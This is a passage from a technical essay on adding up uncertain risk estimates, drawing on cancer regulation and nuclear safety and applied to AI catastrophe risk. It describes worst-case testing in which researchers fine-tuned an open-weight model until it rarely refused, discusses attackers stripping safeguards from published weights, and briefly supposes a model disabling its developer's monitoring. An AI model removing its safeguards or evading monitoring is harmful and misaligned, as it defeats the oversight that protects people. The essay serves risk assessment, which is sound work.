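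Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to say how likely each estimate was and regulators to act on the mean. Finkel wanted regulators to see the whole distribution so that they could choose openly how cautious to be. Both proposals require the assessor to say how cautious each input is. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a figure labeled "conservative" is too high. In the four-factor example, multiplying the cautious inputs gives a figure 27 times the true 95th percentile, but if the assessor has overlooked something that makes success 30 times more likely, that figure is slightly too low.

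### Worst-case tests of AI models

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities can likewise assume that an attacker gets the best performance the model can give (testers call the effort to obtain this *elicitation*), that every safeguard fails, that the attacker is skilled and well funded, and that a successful attack causes the greatest possible harm. Each assumption is defensible, but the combination may be very unlikely.

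OpenAI made several of these assumptions together while preparing to release gpt-oss, a language model with *open weights* (trained parameters that anyone can download). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss until it almost never refused a harmful request, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

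On average, the altered model still scored below o3, an existing model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The retraining raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It made little difference in cybersecurity, since most failures there came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

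This is screening, where stacked assumptions are most useful. But it works only if the test gives an upper bound, and Wallace and colleagues gave reasons why theirs might not. Their training data were limited, their tools were fairly simple, and more extensive retraining might have given the model knowledge that their method did not.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the six most urgent. The exception was a request for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the High threshold the worst-case result fell.

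METR also noted that the review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. As Finkel pointed out about cancer estimates, several cautious assumptions do not make an upper bound if the assessor has excluded a plausible worse case.

The comparison with rival models was uneven in the way Nichols and Zeckhauser warned about. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous but did not retrain the other open-weight models they tested. This understated what those models could do if misused and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Since the researchers still found that gpt-oss added little to the risk from models already available, correcting the imbalance would probably strengthen their conclusion. In the version published at a machine-learning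 conference, Wallace et al. (2026) describe the net new harm from the release as "limited".

The finding applies to one model, and the field has advanced quickly. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below "High" in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached "Critical" in that field. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then, open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

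A test like OpenAI's also covers only part of a pathway. It shows what a model could do for a skilled attacker with millions of dollars, but not how many such attackers exist, how often they would try or how much damage they would cause. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it is usually a mistake to multiply this capability by the number of people who might want to misuse the model, because that treats them all as skilled, well-funded attackers, as in the example of the 1,000 skilled attackers.

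### When the stacked case is the right one

When a model's weights are open, ordinary users can benefit from experts' skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download and run. Only one team has to succeed, and the same people will choose both "no safeguards" and "strong elicitation", so the two are no longer independent worst-case assumptions.

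The developer also cannot undo the release. Suppose a company that hosts its own model needs 30 days to notice and block a new form of misuse, which gives attackers 30 days to exploit it. If the weights are public, attackers may have the three years or so until the model is obsolete, about 36 times as long. An assessor who multiplies by the number of attempts should count attempts over the longer period.

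For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it rather than by how it behaves on release. They argue that ordinary tests show only a lower limit on the model's worst behaviour, and that deliberately tampering with it gives a better idea of the upper limit. Few developers seem to go this far. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Too little caution appears to be more common in this field than too much.

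An assessor could still count the same caution twice. Tse and colleagues also recommend setting the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. That makes sense if the assessor tested the model as released, because the lower threshold allows for what tampering could add. If the assessor tested a tampered version, lowering the threshold for the same reason would count the tampering again. Wider access to the model could still justify a lower threshold, but then the assessor should not also assume the maximum number of attackers.

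*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of access to models, from closed services through conditional downloads to unrestricted ones. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, starting with vetted security partners and publishing the full weights last. An assessor can give a developer's safeguards some credit while the developer can still withdraw access. Assuming the worst case becomes appropriate when the developer decides whether to publish the weights, because a cautious estimate can't change anything once they are published.

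Comparing a new model with those already available is a useful check on the stacked case, because a dangerous ability adds less risk if attackers can already get it elsewhere. But if ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high, although no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase from each release.

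Even when weights cannot be recalled, only some factors should take their worst values. Publishing a model makes it much more likely that attackers will use it without safeguards, but does not mean the largest credible number of groups will attack, as often as they can, with the greatest possible damage. In the four-factor example, suppose open release makes the cautious success rate of about 0.5% practically certain and leaves the other three factors as uncertain as before. The 95th percentile rises from about 270 deaths a year to about 890, and the mean from 74 to about 230. The fully stacked figure of 7,200 is still about eight times the new 95th percentile.

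## Adding the pathways together

The meaning of the sum of the eight figures depends on what kind of figures they are. If they are limits that are certain to hold, the sum is also certain to hold as a limit on the total. If they are means, the sum is the mean of the total. But if they are 95th percentiles, the sum can be well above or well below the total's 95th percentile.

### Adding means

Two of the pathways from the small case each have a yearly chance of 0.01% with probability 90% and 0.1% with probability 10%, so each has a mean of 0.019%. If the two uncertainties are independent, so that learning about one pathway reveals nothing about the other, the total is 0.02% with probability 81% (both chances are low), 0.11% with probability 18% (one is high) and 0.2% with probability 1% (both are high). If a single unknown fact makes both chances high or both low, the total is 0.02% with probability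 90% and 0.2% with probability 10%. In both cases the mean total is 0.038%, the sum of the two pathways' means.

The same holds for any number of pathways. In every possible state of the world, the total is the sum of the separate chances. The assessor can add the chances in each state and then average over the states, or average each pathway first and then add. Both methods add the same numbers in a different order, so they give the same result however the pathways are related.

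This is a strong reason to work with means, because assessors rarely know how their uncertainties are related. But they need a mean for each pathway, and they can't work one out from a limit alone.

### Adding certain bounds

The sum of the chances of several events is the expected number of events. If eight possible catastrophes each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, the expected number is 0.008 a year. The count is zero in a year without a catastrophe and at least one in any other year, so the average count cannot be lower than the chance of at least one catastrophe. This proves the union bound, so if each chance is certain to be at or below its limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is certain to be at or below the sum of the limits.

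If the events are independent, the exact chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the separate chances and the product is the chance that none of the events happens. For eight chances of 0.1%, this gives 0.797%, so the union bound of 0.8% is almost exact. Ten chances of 20% add up to 200%, which is impossible as a probability, while the formula gives 89%. In guidance on chemical mixtures published in 2000, the EPA gives a case in between. Sixteen chemicals that each carry a risk of 2% have a sum of 32% and a true combined risk of 28%. The guidance recommends the full formula whenever there are many chemicals or the risks are not small.

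For independent events, the sum exceeds the exact figure by at most half the square of the sum. When the sum is 0.8%, the gap is at most about 0.003 percentage points, which is far too small to matter in an assessment of rare catastrophes. If an assessor's total looks too high, using the exact formula instead of the sum won't correct it, because the excess must come from the individual limits.

The union bound has a hidden condition, which is that each limit must still hold when the other dangers are present. Lung cancer death rates show what can go wrong when this condition isn't met. Compared with people who had neither exposure, the death rate was about five times as high among asbestos workers who did not smoke, 11 times as high among smokers who did not work with asbestos, and 53 times as high among smokers who did. Treating the two as independent causes predicts about 170 deaths per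 100,000 person-years in that last group, according to the EPA, but the observed figure was about 602.

This kind of interaction matters less when both exposures are low. If one cause alone raises the death rate by 4%, another alone raises it by 10%, and the two increases compound, the total increase is 14.4%, hardly more than the 14% given by addition. The National Academies chapter on aggregation also treats addition as reasonable at low doses, although it reports that addition may understate the joint effect of smoking combined with radon or asbestos by a factor of three to ten.

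AI pathways can interact in a similar way. One team might set an upper limit on the chance that thieves steal a model, assuming that the developer's monitoring works. Another might set an upper limit on the chance that the model disables the monitoring, assuming that nobody is trying to steal it. Each limit could be correct under its own assumption but too low when both dangers exist at once, so the true total could exceed the sum of the two limits.

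### Adding percentiles

Most upper limits on the chance of an AI catastrophe are uncertain, and many mean only that the assessor is 95% confident the chance is below the limit. Suppose that, instead of the two-value estimates, each of the eight chances has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.01% and a 95th percentile of 0.1%, and that the uncertainties are independent. The 95th percentiles still add up to 0.8%.

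No exact formula exists for the distribution of a sum of lognormal quantities. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (Rook and Kerman, 2015) describes a common shortcut, which is to use a lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance as the sum. R. I. Wilkinson used this method at Bell Labs in the 1930s, and Fenton published it in 1960.

For each pathway, the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), which gives 0.027%, so the mean of the total is 0.21%. Variances of independent quantities also add. For *n* identical pathways, the total's own σ is therefore given by

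σ²(total) = ln[1 + (exp(σ²) − 1)/*n*]

With eight pathways, this σ is 0.75 and the median of the total is 0.16%. The 95th percentile is 0.16% × exp(1.645 × 0.75), or about 0.55%. The sum of the separate 95th percentiles is nearly one and a half times that.

With fifty such pathways, the 95th percentiles add up to 5%, while the total has a 95th percentile of about 2.2% and a mean of 1.33%. The more pathways there are, the more their errors cancel, because some chances will be higher than the assessor's middle estimate and others lower. Gaylor and Chen (1996) used this reasoning in *A Simple Upper Limit for the Sum of the Risks* to argue that the usual sum of cancer risks is too conservative, because the risks in a mixture are unlikely to all be at their maximum together.

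The shortcut can be badly wrong for very unlikely totals. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) notes that it can be rather inaccurate when there are few quantities or the spread is wide, especially in the tails, so the figure of 0.55% is approximate. With fifty pathways, the shortcut gives a chance of about one in 42,000 that the total exceeds 5%. That is too low, because the chance that at least one of the fifty exceeds 5% by itself is about one in 4,400. If the other 49 contribute their average of about 1.3%, a single pathway needs to reach only 3.7% to bring the total to 5%, and the chance that at least one does is roughly one in 1,600.

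*High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) explains that an extreme sum of lognormal quantities usually comes from one very large component, not from many moderately large ones. To understand how a total could be far worse than expected, an assessor should therefore look hardest at the pathways with the widest uncertainty.

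### Improbable but not misleading

These figures help to explain why the sums of upper bounds in Cogliano's case studies became more improbable as the number of risks grew, but did not become misleading. In the example, a single chance has a 5% probability of exceeding its limit. The total of eight chances has about a 1.5% probability of exceeding the sum of their limits, and for fifty chances the probability is well below 0.1%. Yet in all three cases, the sum of the limits is 3.75 times the mean of the total.

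The multiple stays the same because each limit is 3.75 times the mean of its own pathway, so the sum of the limits is 3.75 times the sum of the means. If the multiple differs between pathways, the multiple for the total lies between the lowest and the highest, so the total is never more exaggerated than the most exaggerated pathway. But multiplying eight independent factors, each set at 3.75 times its mean, gives a result about 39,000 times the mean of the product.

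For a lognormal estimate, the 95th percentile is never more than about 3.9 times the mean, however uncertain the estimate is. Greater uncertainty raises both the percentile and the mean, and eventually raises the mean faster. For any quantity that can't be negative, the limit is 20 times the mean. A 95th percentile of 100, for example, implies at least a 5% chance of a value of 100 or more, which alone contributes at least 5 to the mean. A sum of 95th percentiles is likewise never more than 20 times the sum of the means.

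Both limits assume that the figures really are 95th percentiles. When an assessor multiplies three cautious factors to get the limit for one pathway, as in the earlier examples, the result can be 31 times that pathway's mean. Eight such limits add up to 31 times the mean of the total, which would mislead most readers. Most of this overstatement comes from multiplying the factors within each pathway, not from adding the pathways together.

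Cogliano also noted that the overall risk depends on whether the separate risks are independent and additive, how many there are, and the shapes of their distributions. Whether a multiple of 3.75 is misleading also depends on the decision. Estimates of cancer risk are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so a factor of four is tolerable there. But if a developer has a mean total of 0.21% and a threshold of 0.5%, the summed limits would put the model above the threshold even though the mean is well below it.

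### Tighter limits on the total

Regulators added upper bounds for years without knowing how much this exaggerated the total. Kodell, Ahn and colleagues noted in *Upper bound risk estimates for mixtures of carcinogens* that nobody had evaluated the exaggeration before their simulations. The excess can be slight when a mixture has few chemicals. A method by Kodell and Chen, cited in the EPA guidance, gave a mixture of two chemicals an upper limit of 4.3 in ten million, compared with 4.9 in ten million from simple addition.

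In another example with four chemicals, the error was largest when all four contributed about equally. When one risk is much larger than the others, it makes up nearly all of the total, so the others can do little to offset it when it is high. Suppose one AI pathway has a limit of 0.73% and the other seven have limits of 0.01% each. The limits still sum to 0.8%, but the 95th percentile of the total is now about 0.75%.

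Gaylor and Chen proposed a limit that an assessor can work out by hand. They restated it in *Strategy for Cost-Effective Reduction of the Sum of Health Risk Estimates* (Gaylor and Chen, 1997):

*L* = Σ*P*ᵢ + √Σ(*L*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ)²

Here *P*ᵢ is the point estimate for risk *i*, *L*ᵢ is its upper limit and Σ means the sum over all the risks. The formula adds the point estimates, but it combines the margins above them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This is exact when the errors are independent and normally distributed, because each 95% margin is then 1.645 standard deviations, and the standard deviations of independent errors combine in the same way.

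When the point estimates are close to zero, Gaylor and Chen drop them and use √Σ*L*ᵢ². Both versions give limits that are too low in the lognormal example.

| Method | Eight pathways | Fifty pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 95th percentiles | 0.8% | 5% |
| Half of that sum | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Gaylor and Chen, with means as point estimates | 0.42% | 1.85% |
| Gaylor and Chen, with medians as point estimates | 0.33% | 1.14% |
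| Gaylor and Chen, point estimates dropped | 0.28% | 0.71% |
| Total's own 95th percentile (approximate) | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| Mean of the total | 0.21% | 1.33% |

With eight pathways and medians as point estimates, the formula gives a 95% limit of 0.33%, but the true total has about a one in six chance of being higher. Using means instead reduces that chance to about one in ten. The formula's limit is too low because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. The formula uses the gap between one pathway's mean and 95th percentile to estimate a standard deviation of 0.045%, but the actual figure is 0.066%.

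Dropping the point estimates is worse, because the simplified limit grows with the square root of the number of pathways, while the mean grows in proportion to the number. In this example, the limit falls below the mean once there are 15 pathways, and with 50 it is about half the mean. A small point estimate is safe to ignore for one chemical, but 50 of them together can make up most of the total.

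*An Evaluation of Risk Estimation Procedures for Mixtures of Carcinogens* (Hwang and Chen, 1999) tested the formula by checking how often its limits covered the true risk. It found that the formula should perform well if each separate limit's actual confidence level is close to its stated one. If some of the separate limits are too cautious or not cautious enough, the combined limit can have the same fault. In AI risk assessment, nobody can check the confidence level of a cautious guess, so the formula could easily make a total look more precise than the judgements behind it.

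The EPA guidance mentions a cruder correction, which it attributes to Cogliano, of dividing the sum by two. In the example, half the sum is 0.4% for eight pathways, which is below the 95th percentile but still almost twice the mean. For fifty pathways, it is 2.5%, which is slightly above the 95th percentile. Halving does reasonably well here, but the right divisor depends on the number of pathways and how uncertain each one is.

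When an assessment covers many chemicals, one poorly studied substance may account for most of the total, so the guidance also recommends calculating the total with and without it. An AI assessor could do the same with the pathway whose limit has the weakest support, and report both totals.

### When the sum of percentiles is too low

The sum of the percentiles can also be too low. Consider two independent risks, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. The 95th percentile of each loss is zero, so their sum is zero. But the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which leaves only a 92.16% chance of losing nothing in total. The 95th percentile of the total loss is therefore 100, and the mean total loss is 8.

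The same arithmetic applies to uncertain probabilities. The 95th percentiles of the eight pathways modelled on chemical B added up to zero, but each pathway had a 5% probability of being dangerous. If the uncertainties are independent, there is a 34% probability that at least one pathway is dangerous.

A less extreme version is harder to notice. Suppose each of the eight lognormal pathways also has a 1% probability that the assessor has misunderstood it completely and its yearly chance is really 10%. This raises the 95th percentile for each pathway only from 0.1% to about 0.115%, and the sum of the eight from 0.8% to 0.92%, but it raises the mean of the total from 0.21% to 1.01%. The mean is now higher than the sum of the 95th percentiles, so an assessor who reported 0.92% as a cautious figure would be understating the average risk.

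Simple addition errs here in the opposite direction from the earlier examples, because most of the risk lies above the percentile the assessor chose. For a lognormal estimate, the error reverses when the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. Few assessors would deliberately give a pathway such a wide range, but a small probability that the estimate is completely wrong has the same effect and is much easier to leave out.

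### How dependence changes the total

Two kinds of dependence between the pathways affect the total in opposite ways. The catastrophes may tend to happen together, or the errors in the assessor's estimates may be correlated.

The EPA guidance illustrates the first form with people exposed to two chemicals. If the people most sensitive to one chemical are also the most sensitive to the other, the more toxic chemical would harm everyone the less toxic one harms, so the combined risk is the larger of the two risks. If sensitivities are unrelated, the formula for independent events applies. If the people most sensitive to one chemical are the least sensitive to the other, the combined risk is the sum of the two, up to a maximum of 100%. The EPA had found no method for using the correlations between pairs to extend this to larger mixtures.

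Stronger links between events lower the chance that at least one will happen. If the eight catastrophes always occurred together, the chance of at least one in a year would be 0.1% instead of 0.8%. A bad year would be worse, though, because all eight would happen.

Adding upper bounds overstates the total less when the errors are linked. If one unknown fact determines all eight lognormal chances, they all reach their 95th percentiles together. The total's 95th percentile is then exactly 0.8%, compared with about 0.55% when the uncertainties are independent. Adding the percentiles is therefore correct in this case, and the sum is no longer improbable in Cogliano's sense.

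| How the pathways are related | Chance of at least one event: eight chances of 0.1% | Chance of at least one event: ten chances of 20% | 95th percentile of the total: eight uncertain chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.797% | 89% | about 0.55% |
| Perfectly linked | 0.1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Unknown | 0.1% to 0.8% | 20% to 100% | no more than 2.6% |

Evidence that events are independent does not show that the errors in estimating their risks are also independent. The National Academies chapter describes a check on whether different types of tumour tend to occur in the same laboratory animals, using untreated animals from 61 rat studies and 62 mouse studies and treated animals from some of them. Most pairs of tumour types showed little correlation and none showed a large one, which is good support for treating the tumours as independent events. But assessors used the same rule to convert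 animal doses to human ones for many chemicals, and an error in that rule could push all their estimates in the same direction.

In an AI assessment, the errors are likely to be partly dependent, because all the pathways start from the same model and several limits often draw on the same tests. If the logarithms of the eight chances have a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of the total is about 0.70%, roughly midway between the independent and perfectly linked cases. With fifty pathways, the same correlation raises the 95th percentile from 2.2% to 4.2%. The benefit of having many pathways largely disappears because shared errors do not cancel. Nuclear engineers meet the same problem when several failure rates in a reactor study come from one set of data.

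### When nobody knows the dependence

Perfectly linked errors are not always the worst case, as the two 4% risks show. If they always occur together, there is a 4% chance of losing 200, so the 95th percentile of the total loss is zero. If they are independent, there is about a 7.8% chance of losing at least 100, so the 95th percentile is 100. When losses are less tightly linked, they can be spread across more scenarios, which can make some loss likely enough to show up at the percentile the assessor uses.

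An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can apply the union bound to the limits themselves. If each of eight limits has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident that all eight hold, the assessor has to cut each limit's chance of error to an eighth of 5%, or 0.625%. In the lognormal example, this raises each limit from 0.1% to about 0.33%, and the total to about 2.6%. That total holds with at least 95% confidence under any dependence, although insurers have found tighter bounds for this situation.

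In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya describe a more general method. An assessor can represent each uncertain quantity by a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the evidence, and calculate a similar pair for the sum. The new pair encloses the sum's true distribution however the quantities depend on each other, provided the original curves were right. Under this method, the 95th percentile of the total for two of the lognormal pathways could be as high as 0.31%, compared with 0.2% when the errors are perfectly linked.

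Ferson and colleagues recommend this approach, which uses numerical methods developed by Williamson and Downs, because analysts often have to choose distributions with little evidence. An analyst who knows only that a pathway's probability lies between zero and 0.1% usually treats every value in that range as equally likely. The mean is then 0.05%, and eight such pathways have a mean total of 0.4%. But the evidence is equally consistent with any mean total from zero to 0.8%, and Ferson and colleagues argue that the analyst should say so.

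This approach is honest, but it gives a wide range. A range from zero to 0.8% will not help a developer decide whether a model meets a threshold of 0.5%. But partial knowledge can narrow the answer. If the assessor can defend a mean of 0.21% for the total, the chance that the total exceeds 0.8% is at most 0.21/0.8, or about 26%, regardless of how the pathways depend on each other or what shape the distributions have.

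### Which figure is the chance of a catastrophe

So far, the example gives a mean of 0.21%, a 95th percentile of 0.55% and a sum of limits of 0.8%. Only the mean is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is next year.

Suppose the assessor thinks the total yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% with probability 90% and 1% with probability 10%. Imagine 100,000 developers in the same position, each with a separate model. The chance is 0.1% for 90,000 of them, so about 90 will cause a catastrophe that year. The chance is 1% for the other 10,000, so about 100 will. The total is about 190 catastrophes, or 0.19% of developers, which is the mean of the uncertain chance. An assessor who used the 95th percentile, which is 1%, as the forecast would predict 1,000 catastrophes.

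The same reasoning applies to a single developer, which cannot tell which of the two groups it belongs to. Its probability of a catastrophe is the mean, calculated by multiplying each possible value of the risk by the probability of that value and adding the results. The 95th percentile describes how high the risk might turn out to be if the assessor learned more, so it is useful for deciding whether to investigate further. Using it as the probability of a catastrophe would count the uncertainty twice, because the mean already includes the possibility that the risk is high.

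Ferson and Kreinovich, in *Representation, Elicitation, and Aggregation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis*, start from the standard rule that a decision-maker should choose the action with the highest expected benefit. When costs rise smoothly with the uncertain quantity, its mean and variance are usually enough to apply the rule. But risk decisions often involve a threshold, and the decision-maker then also needs to know how likely the quantity is to exceed it. Some thresholds come only from regulation, so crossing one may cause no sudden harm but still lead to a fine or an expensive change of technology.

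A developer could be in that position if a regulator set a risk threshold of 0.5% a year. In the lognormal example, the probability that the total exceeds the threshold is about 6% if the uncertainties are independent and just under 10% if they are perfectly linked, while the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.21% in both cases. The model would pass a rule requiring the mean to be below 0.5% but fail one requiring 95% confidence that the total is below 0.5%. If the regulator specified only "0.5%", the developer could choose which rule to apply.

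## How nuclear and aviation engineers total their risks

US nuclear regulators usually compare the mean risk estimate with a threshold. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) add, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, that the mean in typical reactor studies lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile. A reactor's total is therefore supposed to be an average, not a sum of worst cases. In practice it includes many cautious estimates, because engineers can't study every hazard in the same detail.

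### From a power cut to core damage

A *probabilistic risk assessment* starts with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts off a reactor's power supply. An *event tree* then traces what could happen next, branching on whether each safety system works. In a much simplified example, storms cut a reactor's power once in 20 years. If emergency cooling then fails to start, operators try to connect a portable pump, and they fail one time in ten. If they fail, the fuel overheats and the core is damaged. The yearly frequency of core damage is 0.05 × the chance that emergency cooling fails × 0.1.

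A *fault tree* supplies the missing number by working backwards from the failure to its causes. This reactor has two lines of cooling equipment, each with a pump and a diesel generator, and both draw water through one valve. Cooling fails if the valve sticks or if both lines fail. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that causes the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed. This system has five minimal cut sets. After a storm, each pump fails with probability 2%, each generator with probability 5% and the valve with probability 0.1%. After a severe earthquake, the figures are 40%, 60% and 20%.

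| Minimal cut set | After a storm | After a severe earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.1% | 20% |
| Both pumps | 0.04% | 16% |
| Pump 1 and generator 2 | 0.1% | 24% |
| Pump 2 and generator 1 | 0.1% | 24% |
| Both generators | 0.25% | 36% |
| Sum (rare-event approximation) | 0.590% | 120% |
| Minimal cut upper bound | 0.589% | 75% |
| Exact chance that cooling fails | 0.576% | 66% |

The *rare-event approximation* is simply the sum of the cut sets, which is the union bound again. The *minimal cut upper bound* treats the cut sets as independent events and uses the exact formula for the chance that at least one happens. The result is still slightly too high, because cut sets share parts. When generator 1 fails, two of the five sets are already half complete, so they tend to occur together. The choice of formula hardly matters for the storm, but for the earthquake the simple sum is an impossible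 120%. (Even the "exact" figure assumes that the parts fail independently, which is doubtful when one earthquake shakes them all.)

With the simple sum, the frequency of core damage from storms is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.0059 = 0.0000295 per year, or 29.5 per million years. Engineers repeat the calculation for every other initiating event and add the frequencies. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2021, confirms that mean frequencies can be added whatever the shapes of their distributions. Because a reactor can't be running and shut down at once, engineers weight the frequency for each operating state by the share of time the reactor spends in it. If the frequency is 20 per million years at full power and 60 during shutdowns, and the reactor is shut down for a tenth of the time, the total is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 per million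 years, whereas adding the two frequencies without weights would give 80.

Even the best-studied parts of the model include some cautious assumptions. Analysts usually assume that every safety system that fails does so at the moment it is needed, although it might run for hours first. This assumption gives operators the least time to respond and so the highest chance of error. Drouin and colleagues note that nobody can tell how much this adds to the estimated risk without building a more detailed model.

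### Parts that share one uncertain failure rate

The relationship between uncertainties affects the mean of a product, though not the mean of a sum, and the probability of a cut set is a product. Suppose there is a 90% probability that the generators fail 2.63% of the time and a 10% probability that they fail 26.3% of the time. The mean is 5%, as in the table, and squaring it gives 0.25% for both failing. But the generators are the same model, and the analysts estimated their reliability from the same records, so if one is worse than expected, the other is too. The true mean probability that both fail is 0.9 × (2.63%)² + 0.1 × (26.3%)², or about 0.75%, three times as high.

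If the pumps' failure probability is just as uncertain, the figure for both pumps also triples, to 0.12%. The sum of the five cut sets then doubles to about 1.18%, and the core damage frequency from storms rises from 29.5 to about 59 per million years, even though the equipment is the same.

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and engineers now call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. It follows from the definition of variance. For any uncertain failure probability *X*,

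mean of *X*² = (mean of *X*)² + variance of *X*

so squaring the mean always gives too low a figure unless the analyst knows *X* exactly. If *X* is lognormal with median *m*, its mean is *m*·exp(σ²/2) and the mean of its square is *m*²·exp(2σ²). Dividing the second by the square of the first gives exp(σ²). When the 95th percentile is ten times the median, σ is 1.40 and the ratio is about 7. For three identical parts the ratio is exp(3σ²), or more than 350. Very unreliable parts have smaller ratios, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

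Drouin and colleagues take a milder case from Apostolakis and Kaplan's data, in which two valves must both fail to open. Treating the valves' failure rates as unrelated gives a mean probability of 2.3 in a million, while the correct figure is 6.0 in a million. It also makes the variance about 50 times too low.

A simulation can easily correct for this by drawing one failure rate on each run and applying it to every part whose estimate comes from the same data. Engineers still need a separate allowance for *common-cause failures*, in which one physical cause, such as a maintenance error, disables several parts together, so the same two pumps may need both corrections.

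Ignoring the correlation can also remove cut sets from the analysis. A real reactor model has so many cut sets that the software discards those with a frequency below a cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. It would discard a cut set with an apparent frequency of 0.5 in a billion per year, even if the correlation made the true mean seven times as high.

### Dropping the small hazards

Engineers shorten the list of hazards by *screening*. Some hazards, such as an avalanche at a desert plant, need no calculation. Drouin and colleagues describe how to screen the others, starting with a bounding estimate that combines the highest credible frequency with the worst credible outcome. The analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers never work. If this estimate is negligible, the hazard needs no further study. Otherwise the analyst tries a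 less extreme estimate, and if necessary a realistic one.

Nuclear engineers apply strict tests before dropping an initiating event from the total. They can drop one if its mean frequency is below one in 100 million per year. They can drop one with a frequency of up to one in a million per year only if that frequency is also less than a tenth of the core damage frequency from internal faults, and at least two separate lines of safety equipment would also have to fail. They must also check milder versions of the same hazard, because the largest conceivable flood may be rare enough to ignore at a site where the 100-year flood is a real danger.

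If an accident requires three human errors, each with a chance of one in 1,000, multiplying the chances gives one in a billion. But a confused or ill operator could make all three. Drouin and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum of one in 100,000 for the combined chance of all the human errors in a sequence, unless a detailed study of how the errors depend on each other justifies a lower figure.

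Many negligible risks can add up to a large one. Suppose fires in the rooms that engineers have modelled damage the core 20 times per million years. Engineers can drop a room from the analysis if its fires would damage the core less than 0.1 times per million years. If they dropped 200 rooms at 0.09 each, they would leave out another 18 per million years, nearly half the true total. The NRC manual therefore also requires the dropped rooms together to contribute less than 5% of the fire risk, which would allow engineers to drop only about a dozen of these rooms.

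A similar limit applies to accident sequences. Each omitted sequence should contribute less than 1% of the risk from its hazard, and all the omitted sequences together should contribute less than 5%. The combined limit takes precedence, so an analyst can't split a serious sequence into pieces small enough to discard. Splitting causes the opposite problem in a sum of upper bounds, where extra headings push the total up.

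When engineers screen hazards, one whose bounding estimate is just below the limit counts as zero, while one just above it may enter the total at its full bounding value if nobody studies it further. The IAEA accepts adding such a bounding value to the means of other hazards, but warns that the total is a correct mean only if the added value is also a mean.

### Hazards modelled with unequal caution

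At one US plant, a single crude figure of this kind took the total past a regulatory guideline. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, had developed a procedure for combining risks from different hazards, and a group of reactor owners tried it at two plants. The IAEA reports the results for the first plant, here converted to events per million years:

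| Hazard | Core damage | Large early release of radioactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fire | 54.7 | 5.85 |
| Internal faults | 17.8 | 0.95 |
| Earthquake | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Internal flood | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 81.3 | 14.1 |
| US guideline | 100 | 10 |

The plant had no estimate of how often earthquakes would cause a large release, so the analysts assumed that every earthquake that damaged the core would also cause a large release. As a result, the two earthquake figures are identical, and earthquakes account for 9% of core damage but 52% of large releases.

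Without the earthquake figure, the total for large releases would be about 6.9. In the fire model, about 11% of core damage leads to a large release. If the same share applied to earthquakes, the total would be about 7.6, well below the guideline. The share may well be higher for earthquakes, since they can damage the containment building too, but it would have to reach 43% before the total exceeded the guideline, and the table doesn't show whether it does.

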